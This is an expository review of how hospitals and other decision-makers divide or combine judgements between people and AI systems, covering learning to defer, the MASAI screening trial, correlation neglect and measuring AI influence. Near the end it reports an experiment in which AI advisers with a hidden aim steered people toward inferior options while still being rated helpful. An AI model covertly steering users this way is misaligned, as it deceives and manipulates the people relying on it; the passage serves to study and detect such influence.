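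A division that works well on average can still treat some groups worse. Madras and colleagues added a penalty for unequal rates of false alarms and missed cases between groups. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, point out that this method needs each patient's group at the time of the decision, which a hospital may not know. They trained a separate model for each group, such as an age group or sex, and a gating function that uses only the image to weight these models and the clinician. Another component combines the weighted answers, so the system can leave a case to the AI, pass it to the clinician or merge their judgements. On public medical images, it achieved better trade-offs between accuracy, equality between groups and clinicians' time than methods that treat fairness and cooperation separately.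 Because these tests used image collections, they could not measure how clinicians' work changes once a system chooses their cases.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The main field test of dividing cases is MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there, although the great majority of women screened have no cancer. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support.

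In the AI group, a program scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first looked at the examination without marks, and could then see the program's marks on suspicious areas. The radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for more tests. MASAI therefore varied the radiologists' effort from case to case, but left no case to the AI alone.

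*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

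| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

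Radiologists found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never cause harm, so finding more of them can lead to unnecessary treatment, although about half of the additional ones were high-grade.

The researchers had planned to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20 percent. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the procedure met this criterion. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

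The trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), broke down the results by risk score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The program did not score 306 of them.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
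| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

About two thirds of the radiologists' readings in this group were for women with scores of 1 to 7, and the radiologists found 6 of the 244 cancers among these women. Letting the AI clear them without a radiologist would save most of the remaining work but miss those six cancers. Lång and colleagues favoured leaving the final decision with radiologists, partly because the legal and ethical questions about AI reading alone were unsettled.

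The MASAI trial cannot show how much of the gain came from dividing the cases and how much from the scores and marks. Lång and colleagues expected the scores to help by themselves, because a radiologist who knows cancer is likely will look harder. The trial was also limited to one AI system and one reading centre, with mostly experienced radiologists.

Evidence from elsewhere supports the same conclusion, though the arrangements differ. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports that in Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which is closer to a test of full automation, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) gives this result alongside MASAI's and advises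 against averaging such trials, because they addressed different questions.

### When to automate and what to show

A hospital that divides its cases between a program and a doctor must also choose whether to show the doctor the program's view of the cases passed to the doctor. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a way to make both choices from one set of measurements and tested it on fact-checking.

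Their AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true. If the probability is x, the AI alone will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The economists measured V(x), the share of correct answers from people shown x. The AI should decide alone wherever its own accuracy exceeds V(x), and people should decide the rest.

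In the first round, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements. They did worse than the AI alone when the probability it gave was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, and better when it was in between. At 50 percent, where the AI's answer was no better than a guess, people were right 62 percent of the time. A second round, with new participants, compared five policies.

| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
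|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No AI view | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | No AI view | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3 percent. Dividing the cases between people and the AI did better than that, and better than having people decide every case with the AI's help. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its assessment of the rest made almost no difference.

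People lost accuracy mainly because they trusted themselves too much. When participants in the first round were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. An earlier study found instead that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and weren't overconfident, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its doctors resemble online fact-checkers.

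Withholding the AI's view, or making it vaguer, can help if a confident AI makes people careless. Suppose doctors judge 66 percent of patients correctly when they see a probability of 60 percent, and 74 percent correctly when they see 80 percent. With equal numbers of both kinds of patient, they are right 70 percent of the time. If they would judge 72 percent of these patients correctly when told only that the probability averages 70 percent, the vaguer message is better. Agarwal and colleagues found no such case in their data. People spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was undecided, but the benefit of the information outweighed the lost effort. The researchers cite other experiments in which withholding or blurring the AI's view did improve results.

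In an August 2026 version of the paper, they estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, and internet access. The AI alone would judge 86.4 percent of statements correctly. The best division would still give people 13.9 percent of cases, down from 45.5 percent with GPT-4o, but would improve on the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. That is roughly 35 human decisions for each additional correct answer, compared with 20 with GPT-4o. If people decided every case while seeing the AI's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0 percent.

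These estimates reuse the human results from 2024. When the economists checked 20 of the AI's apparent errors, they found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. The remaining role for people in this task may therefore be even smaller, though the participants were amateurs and an expert fact-checker might add more.

### Dividing one case by stage

The program and the doctor can also divide the stages of every case. The program might collect the records and calculate the risk, while the doctor frames the question and chooses what to do. Researchers have seldom tested this. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* points out that only three of the more than 100 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues summarised split a task according to what people and machines each did best.

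The order of the stages affects which errors get through. As a gatekeeper, the program sees every patient first and sends home those it considers safe, so a patient with a heart attack is admitted only if both the program and the doctor detect it. As a second opinion, the program reviews the patients whom the doctor would send home, so either can catch the heart attack. If each catches 90 percent of heart attacks and their errors are unrelated, the gatekeeper arrangement catches 81 percent and the second opinion 99 percent. The second opinion also leads to more needless admissions, since either can cause one.

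*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) summarises Dai and Singh's (2023) advice for medical care, which is to use AI as a gatekeeper for low-risk patients, where needless treatment is the main worry, and as a second opinion for high-risk patients, where a missed diagnosis is worse. For some patients in between, where uncertainty was greatest, the best choice was not to use AI.

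Afroogh and colleagues propose assigning roles by risk and complexity. The AI would work alone on simple, low-risk tasks and act as a critic of human decisions on complex, high-risk ones. They also separate initiative (who starts a task), control (who oversees it) and the right to decide. For instance, the AI could start a review whenever a blood test comes back, while the doctor oversees the review and makes the decision. These distinctions are useful, but the scheme is conceptual and they did not test it. They also hold that there is never a good reason to leave AI out entirely, which is hard to reconcile with the advice they quote from Dai and Singh.

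Dividing a decision by stage works only if errors can still be found later. If the program gathers the evidence and overlooks an old scan, a doctor who sees only its summary has no reason to ask for the scan. The hospital can test for this by giving doctors the full records for a sample of patients and counting how often their decisions change.

### Five protocols compared

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, compared five ways of arranging the same diagnostic work. In the least familiar one, which they call displacement, a clinician gives a diagnosis without seeing the AI's answer. If the AI agrees, the diagnosis stands. If it disagrees, another clinician, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, makes the final diagnosis.

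| Protocol | Knee scans | Heart traces | Spinal X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Clinician sees the AI's answer with the case | 84% | 82% | – | – |
| Clinician answers first, then sees the AI's answer | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Another clinician settles disagreements (displacement) | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

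Displacement scored highest in three of the four studies, though its lead on spinal X-rays was not significant. The studies come from the same research group as the seven clinical studies described earlier and appear to overlap with them, so they are not independent confirmation. On heart traces, two of the three shared protocols did worse than the AI alone, which contradicts the paper's claim that involving both people and AI always beat using either alone.

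No clinicians actually worked under displacement. Cabitza and colleagues simulated it by drawing recorded answers at random from different participants. Their formula for predicting its accuracy needs only the average accuracy of the clinicians, H, and of the AI, A:

H × A + (1 − H) × A × H + H × (1 − A) × H

The terms cover the cases where the first clinician and the AI are both right, where only the AI is right and the second clinician sides with it, and where only the first clinician is right and the second agrees. For the chest-pain example, with H = 0.80 and A = 0.85, the formula gives 91 percent.

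That figure is probably too high, because it assumes that everyone's errors are unrelated. In the earlier table, the doctor and the program are both right about 700 patients, both wrong about 50, and disagree about 250. Of those 250, the first doctor was right about 100 and the program about 150, so a colleague who settles the disagreements must be right about more than 150 to beat the program. A colleague who is right about 80 percent of them would bring the total to 900. One who tends to make the same mistakes as the first doctor might be right about only 100, for a total of 800, which is worse than the program alone. The endoscopy study also suggests that the formula can overestimate, since it predicted 89 percent and the simulation gave 85.

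Displacement needs 1,250 readings for the 1,000 patients, compared with 400 under the simple deferral rule. It is better suited to work where two people already look at many cases, such as breast screening, than to a night shift with one doctor.

### How a division goes wrong

The program can be overconfident about a new kind of patient. Suppose a dialysis clinic opens nearby, and 100 of the next 600 routine patients come from it. The program reports its usual 95 percent confidence for them but is right about only 60. The total number of correct decisions under the division falls from 860 to 825, and no doctor sees these 100 patients. Punzi and colleagues recommend watching for changes in the data and measuring accuracy separately for different subsets of patients, because a change may affect only some cases.

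Corrections from doctors won't reveal this failure if they come only from deferred cases. The hospital also needs outcomes for the cases the program kept, such as which patients came back with a heart attack. It should have a doctor judge a random sample of those cases too. A 5 percent sample of the 600 would include only about five of the dialysis patients, so the hospital should sample new or unusual groups more heavily.

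People also change their habits when a rule selects their cases. When Agarwal and colleagues' participants did not see the AI's view, they correctly judged 61 percent of the statements that it rated as probably false. They correctly judged 73 percent of other such statements when they learned that these had only a 24 percent chance of being true. That change was an improvement, but a doctor who knows that the program sends only difficult patients may start to admit nearly all of them, and a doctor who seldom sees ordinary patients may lose some skill at recognising them. Warning signs are a shift in how often the doctor admits deferred patients, or a drop in accuracy on easy cases mixed in among the hard ones.

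Difficult cases take longer too. If the doctor spends two minutes on each routine patient and seven on each difficult one, reading all 1,000 takes about 67 hours and reading only the 400 difficult ones takes 47. The division removes 60 percent of the readings but only 30 percent of the reading time. If a hospital cuts its staff in proportion to the readings, its doctors will have to rush the cases it wanted them to judge carefully. MASAI counted readings and did not measure the time saved.

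Finally, estimates of skill go out of date. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most deferral rules come from a fixed set of past decisions. But doctors leave, gain experience or fall out of practice. If the doctor's accuracy on the 400 deferred patients slips from 72.5 to 68 percent, the division results in 842 correct decisions, fewer than the program alone. The division also does worse than the program alone if an update raises the program's accuracy on those patients above the doctor's and nobody changes the rule.

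*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* addresses this by studying rules that keep updating their estimates of each party's abilities during use, within limits on workload. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* describes a 2024 method by Tailor and colleagues that adapts the rule to an unfamiliar expert, such as a new member of staff, using a small set of that person's answers. More simply, a hospital can have the program record its own answer for every deferred patient before the doctor decides. This requires no extra readings and shows each month whether the doctor is still the better judge of those 400.

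## Combining two judgements on the same case

When the doctor and the program both judge every patient, someone has to turn two opinions into one decision. Usually the doctor does this, after reading the program's advice. To do it well, the doctor needs to know how reliable the advice is and how much of it repeats what the doctor already knows.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 chest-pain patients have a blood clot in the lung, so the odds of a clot are 1 to 9 before any test. A blood test is positive for 90 of the 100 patients with a clot and for 90 of the 900 without one. A positive result is nine times as likely in a patient with a clot, so it multiplies the odds by 9, making them 9 to 9, or a 50 percent chance. Counting patients gives the same result, since 90 of the 180 patients who test positive have a clot.

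The doctor sees a positive test and correctly estimates a 50 percent chance of a clot. The program then warns of a clot, but its warning rests entirely on the same test. A doctor who takes the warning as new evidence multiplies the odds by 9 again, getting 81 to 9, and is now 90 percent sure. The true figure is still 50 percent, because the program gives this warning for all 180 patients who test positive.

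An estimate of 90 percent would be right if the warning came from a separate test of the same quality. That test would be positive for 81 of the 90 patients with a clot and for only 9 of the 90 without one. The doctor has treated one test as two independent tests, an error called correlation neglect.

Agreement is much stronger evidence when the two parties have looked at different information. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Saurabh Amin and colleagues at MIT give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and raise a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy people. An alarm from either one, taken by itself, means a 6.5 percent chance of disease. If both raise the alarm and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1 percent.

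### New information minus misuse

Amin and colleagues built a general model of this problem. For squared error and similar measures, they prove that:

Gain from the AI's advice = value of its new information − penalty for using it badly

The gain from an AI's advice is the reduction in a person's average error compared with working alone. The value of the new information is the reduction that a perfect reasoner would achieve by adding the advice to everything the person knows. The penalty is the distance between the person's actual decisions and the perfect reasoner's. If the penalty is larger than the value, the advice increases the person's average error. An AI can also score better on tests without adding any value, if it improves only at what the person already knew.

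The model treats knowledge as a collection of cues, such as a laboratory result or a swollen calf. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has. If the AI uses 20 cues and the doctor has 12 of them, λ is 0.6.

The task in the model is to estimate a quantity. Each party's strength is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, and it grows with the number of cues. Let P be the strength of what everyone knows beforehand, H the person's strength, A the AI's, and T the sum of all three. The average squared errors are then:

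- Person alone: 1 / (P + H)
- AI alone: 1 / (P + A)
- Person with the AI's advice, ignoring overlap: 1 / T + 2λA / T²

If the advice were fully independent, the pair's error would be 1 / T. The rest of the error comes from overlap, both because the advice adds less new information and because the shared information is counted twice.

These formulas produce different regimes. Augmentation means that the advice improves on the person alone, and impairment means that it makes the person worse. In complementarity the pair beats both parties, and in automation the AI does best alone. If P and H are both 1, the formulas give these results, with the AI's strength as a multiple of the person's:

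| Overlap | Person does best alone | Pair does best | AI does best alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (25%) | Never | Below 2.56 | Above 2.56 |
| Middle (60%) | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | Above 1.21 |
| High (85%) | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When overlap is below 50 percent, even a weak AI adds more than it repeats, so its advice always helps. Between 50 percent and a higher threshold, which is 75 percent with these numbers, a weak AI's advice does harm, and a hospital should withhold it until the AI improves. Above that threshold, the pair is never the best choice, so the stronger party should decide alone.

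### Why the model ends in automation

A perfect reasoner with both sources could never do worse than the AI alone, so in this model the AI does better alone only because people misuse its advice. At 60 percent overlap, the AI would have to be 1.67 times as strong as the doctor to have every cue the doctor has. But once it is 1.21 times as strong, it already does better alone than the doctor does with its advice. Between those two strengths, the doctor still has cues that the AI lacks, but counting the shared evidence twice hurts the doctor's judgement more than those cues help it.

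Amin and colleagues call automation unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not. That conclusion depends on several assumptions. People must never learn to allow for overlap. There must be some overlap, because without any the pair always beats the AI. The overlap must also stay the same as the AI improves, so the model has the AI pick up cues at random from a fixed pool. New sensors would change that pool, as would a doctor who began to look for different things. Finally, average error must be all that matters, which leaves out the law and the cost of staff time.

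The AI must also be able to become strong enough to do better alone, and a fixed pool of cues can prevent this. Suppose the doctor has 40 equally useful cues and the patient's records also contain 40, but only 10 are in both sets. The overlap will be about 25 percent however much of the records the AI uses. But once the AI has used all 40 of its cues, it is only as strong as the doctor, far short of the 2.56 at which it would do better alone. A doctor who learns a great deal at the bedside that nobody records may therefore stay useful indefinitely, even without getting any better at using advice.

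### Distrust as protection

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, adds trust to the model and applies it to yes-or-no decisions. It shows that too little trust can partly cancel double counting. A doctor who gives the repeated clot warning half its proper weight multiplies the odds by 3, the square root of 9, and reaches 75 percent. That is still too high, but closer to the truth than 90 percent.

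If people ignore overlap completely and give a weak AI's advice full weight, the advice can do harm once overlap exceeds 50 percent. If they give it half weight, it can do harm only above 75 percent. But when the AI is strong, people who distrust it waste good advice. At 50 percent overlap, the AI alone does better than the pair once it is 1.41 times as strong as the person, if the person gives its advice half weight. At full weight, the threshold is 1.62 times.

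Kong and colleagues tested the model on 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people, who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's response. Their accuracy rose from 61.2 to 82.4 percent. People with GPT-4o's help scored 85.1 percent, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4. People helped by Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker AI, scored 79.5 percent and Llama alone scored 78.7, a difference that could be due to chance. Riedl and Weidmann had found that people who could discuss questions with GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o alone in the same subjects. Kong and colleagues kept only the cases in which the AI recommended a definite answer, which may explain why their result differs.

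People gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that a perfect reasoner would have given it. There was little risk of counting the same information twice, since the estimated overlap between what the person and the AI knew was 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama. The overlap was about 20 percent in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. Distrust was mostly unhelpful in this setting, but some may be useful when a doctor and a program read the same scan, because their information may overlap more.

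### Radiologists and an AI's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays from 324 past patients. An AI assessed the same X-rays. The radiologists worked with and without the AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI was not given. Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer.

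Accuracy was measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a condition gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78 percent of the radiologists. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 percent, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, however, brought their estimates 4 percent closer to the specialists' answers.

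The average effect was flat because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when the AI was uncertain, and when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent.

The explanation that best fits the data is that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its evidence as independent of theirs. Underweighting alone can't do harm, because a person who adjusts their judgement too little, but in the right direction, misses some useful changes of mind without making any bad ones. The harm came from ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and the radiologists' own. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the two sources better, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to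 the AI alone.

In a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that they underweight AI advice. But the weight they give it can change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for clots in the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12 percent. Some rejected half and others accepted nearly all. Patient mortality did not change. We can't tell from rates of agreement whether the radiologists had learned when the AI was right or had started to defer to it.

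### Who answers first

A hospital can make doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing the work so that people have to think about the case themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues warn in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025) that people may cling to their first guess and undervalue good advice.

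Direct comparisons give little support to having people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, in which an AI wrote a commentary on where its diagnosis and the clinician's agreed and differed. Clinicians scored 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when they gave theirs first, which was not a significant difference. Those using conventional resources scored 75 percent. Cabitza and colleagues' results on knee scans and heart traces favoured showing people the AI's answer along with the case.

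The AI worked normally in all of these studies. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when it malfunctions. Forty-eight physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before answering, while the other half answered first and could change their answer after seeing it. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, then made its recommendations worse with each block of ten sounds. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

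| Block | AI right | Physicians right with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | More than 60%, but less than without the AI |
| 3 | 50% | More than 50%, but less than without the AI |
| 4 | 0% | 58.3% |

The physicians' first answers, given before they saw any advice, stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the sounds did not get harder to judge. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

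Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation didn't help. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, physicians who answered first scored 52.1 percent, while those who saw the AI's recommendation first scored 64.6 percent. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to agree with the AI gave up a correct answer.

The most likely reason is that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their first answers had fallen by the third block, though those answers were as good as before. Their trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the fourth block. Someone who has heard that a system is 96 percent accurate may reasonably take a disagreement with it as a sign that they are wrong. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest this explanation, along with automation bias.

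The study is better evidence that committing first fails to protect people from a broken AI than that it makes them perform worse. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so the gap of 12.5 points in the last block could be due to chance. The blocks also came in the same order for everyone, and the last one combined two faults. The 2021 result may still hold for an AI that makes occasional errors. Committing first makes a doctor think about the patient, but it doesn't show whether the AI still works. Agarwal and colleagues found no effect of order on the quality of diagnosis across their whole experiment. In one version, 35 radiologists judged every case without the AI before judging it with the AI.

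Committing first also leaves a record of independent answers. The doctor and the program in the chest-pain example normally disagree about 25 percent of patients. If all the program's answers became wrong, they would disagree about every patient the doctor judged correctly, which is 80 percent. Counting disagreements would reveal the fault within a day or two, even if no doctor noticed it. Schlicker and colleagues likewise expect hospitals and developers to be better able than busy physicians to detect malfunctions.

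### Showing confidence

A bare recommendation gives the doctor no way to distinguish the program's strong answers from its weak ones. Suppose the program reports high confidence for the 600 routine patients and lower confidence for the other 400, and the doctor marks each first answer as sure or unsure. Their 250 disagreements might look like this:

| Program's confidence | Doctor | Patients | Doctor right | Program right |
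|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Sure | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| High | Unsure | 70 | 8 | 62 |
| Lower | Sure | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Lower | Unsure | 80 | 25 | 55 |

The doctor should overrule the program only when the doctor is sure and the program isn't. That would get 190 of the disagreements right, for a total of 890 correct decisions, compared with the selective doctor's 880. A doctor who is sure but doesn't know how confident the program is can't separate the 70 patients for whom overruling is a good idea from the 30 for whom it isn't.

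People often misuse the AI's probabilities. Seeing them made the amateur fact-checkers described earlier more accurate, but it didn't help the radiologists on average, and middling probabilities made them less accurate. Adam Zewe's report on the MIT group's work for MIT News, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026), suggests that a screen could show the AI's uncertainty and prompt the radiologist to look for other information. The prompt may matter more than the probability, since the radiologists in the experiment already had the probability. A hospital could also hide the middling probabilities and test whether its doctors do better without them.

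A researcher on the radiology work, in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, proposed training people to reason about probabilities and building AI with its human users in mind. Amin and colleagues similarly recommend training AI to predict what people miss, and designing screens that separate the AI's new information from what the user already has. For the clot patients, the program could show its estimate with and without the blood test. If the warning disappears without the test, the doctor knows not to count the test result twice.

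### Showing reasons

Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-study in which most experiments found no significant gain in accuracy from explanations, even though reading the program's reasons seems likely to help a doctor spot the bad ones. There are exceptions, such as a 2019 experiment on detecting deception. Several other studies found that explanations made people accept more of the AI's recommendations, or fewer, regardless of whether the recommendations were correct.

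An explanation can therefore raise accuracy without improving anyone's judgement. Suppose a doctor can't tell good advice from bad and accepts half of each. In the 250 disagreements, the doctor accepts good advice for 75 patients and corrects the program's error for 50, which brings the total to 825 correct decisions. The hospital then adds persuasive explanations, and the doctor accepts 90 percent of the advice, still without telling good from bad. The doctor now accepts good advice for 135 patients and corrects errors for only 10, which brings the total to 845 correct decisions.

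The hospital would record an improvement of two percentage points, but the results would be identical to the deferential doctor's and worse than the program's 850. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore recommend measuring people's reliance on the AI as well as their accuracy. If an explanation works as intended, doctors will accept more of the AI's good advice and correct more of its errors. Explanations may help more when doctors also get outcome feedback, since they can then learn which reasons to believe.

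### Merging the answers by formula

A hospital can also take the job of combining the answers away from the doctor. The doctor and the program each give a probability without seeing the other's, and a formula turns the two into one. A common method adds up their evidence in log-odds:

Combined evidence = a × doctor's evidence + b × program's evidence

The weights a and b come from past cases with known answers. In Kong and colleagues' model, if the doctor and the program are equally strong, both weights should be 1 / (1 + λ). For the clot patients, each party's evidence multiplies the odds by 9. With no overlap, both weights are 1 and the combined estimate is 90 percent. With 50 percent overlap, the weights are two thirds and the estimate is about 68 percent. With complete overlap, they are one half and the estimate is 50 percent, the same as either party's evidence would give alone. The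 formula avoids double counting even if nobody notices the overlap, provided that the past cases resemble the new ones.

In 2022 Mark Steyvers and colleagues published a model of this kind that combines the predictions and confidence scores of people and algorithms. Their university, UC Irvine (2022), announced that it can improve performance, and Amin and colleagues count it among the successes in classifying images. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how well a formula could have combined their radiologists' unaided estimates with the AI's. It reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, whereas the radiologists had not benefited from combining the same two sources themselves.

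A formula for combining judgements can do worse than people when it leaves out information they can see. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that settled disagreements using only the person's stated confidence and the AI's past accuracy on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92 percent of disagreements, while people had followed it in 70 percent, and accuracy rose from 85.1 to 87.7 percent. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than people. Kong and colleagues think this is because people could read and judge the weaker model's reasoning.

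A formula could also apply the rule of overruling the program only when the doctor is sure and the program isn't, and it would make the same 890 correct decisions. Because the hospital would be choosing the rule using the same cases on which it measured the result, it should expect somewhat lower accuracy on new patients and test the rule on them first. Peng and colleagues proved that no fixed formula is safe without such data. A formula also can't settle choices between defensible options, because those choices have no right answers from which to learn the weights.

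With a formula, the doctor still contributes a judgement to every case but no longer makes the final choice. If the hospital allowed overrides, the doctor would again have the problem of combining two opinions mentally. A doctor determined to admit a patient could also report 99 percent instead of 80 to ensure that the formula results in admission. Agarwal and colleagues expect that people might respond strategically in this way and leave the problem to future research.

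## Judgement calls with no single right answer

The hospital could score its doctor and program because a later check showed which patients had needed admission. Some decisions can never be checked this way. A judgement call is a choice between options that are each defensible on the evidence, and people choose based on their priorities, experience and assumptions.

The selective doctor and the program together made 120 errors in 1,000 patients. Suppose that 30 were heart attacks missed within 30 days and 90 were needless admissions. A more cautious policy would admit more people and might miss only 10 heart attacks but cause 190 needless admissions.

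| Policy | Missed heart attacks | Needless admissions | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 30 | 90 | 880 |
| Cautious | 10 | 190 | 800 |

The current policy is right for 80 more patients than the cautious one, but this comparison counts a missed heart attack and a needless admission equally. If one missed heart attack is as bad as k needless admissions, the current policy does as much harm as 30k + 90 needless admissions, and the cautious one as much as 10k + 190. These are equal when k is 5, so a hospital that would accept more than five needless admissions to prevent one missed heart attack should choose the cautious policy. Research can estimate the harm from each kind of error, but the hospital can't determine what k ought to be by collecting more patient records.

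### Measuring influence without a right answer

Studies of reliance on AI usually count how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026) that this method only works when there is a right answer. Their alternative is to change which option the AI favours and see how far people's choices move.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients have a stable narrowing of a heart artery, and the evidence supports treating them either with medicine alone or with a stent, a small tube that holds the artery open. A coin flip decides which treatment the program favours for each patient. If the doctor chooses a stent for 80 of the 100 patients for whom the program favours one, and for 30 of the other 100, then:

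Influence = 80% − 30% = 50 percentage points

With 200 patients, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. The hospital should run this test on old records, because randomly skewing the advice for real patients would be hard to justify.

The coin flip is essential because the doctor's agreement with the program on 150 of the 200 patients doesn't show that either influenced the other. A doctor and a program that had learned from the same guideline might agree just as often.

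It also matters whether people know about the influence, and asking them if the advice was useful is a poor way to find out. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which two AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. These advisers raised the odds that people preferred such an option roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial scenarios, 86.8 percent of participants still called one of them helpful and 78.9 percent said the same of the other, compared with 97.5 percent for a neutral adviser. A better test is to ask people why they made their choice and compare their reasons with the measured influence.

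Another measure comes from transcripts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to attribute the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The classifier credited people with about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the work. This helps track who decides what, but the classifier may well credit a person with a decision when they pick the approach that the agent has just argued for.

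### A trial with a coin flip

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran such a test at Anthropic and published it in October 2026. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of an action, each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code. They worked for a fictional farming cooperative whose board had to decide whether to expand or end an advisory service for its members. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent but had not defined productivity.

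Each analyst made four analytical choices and a final recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time | Compare levels and adjust for differences between farms |
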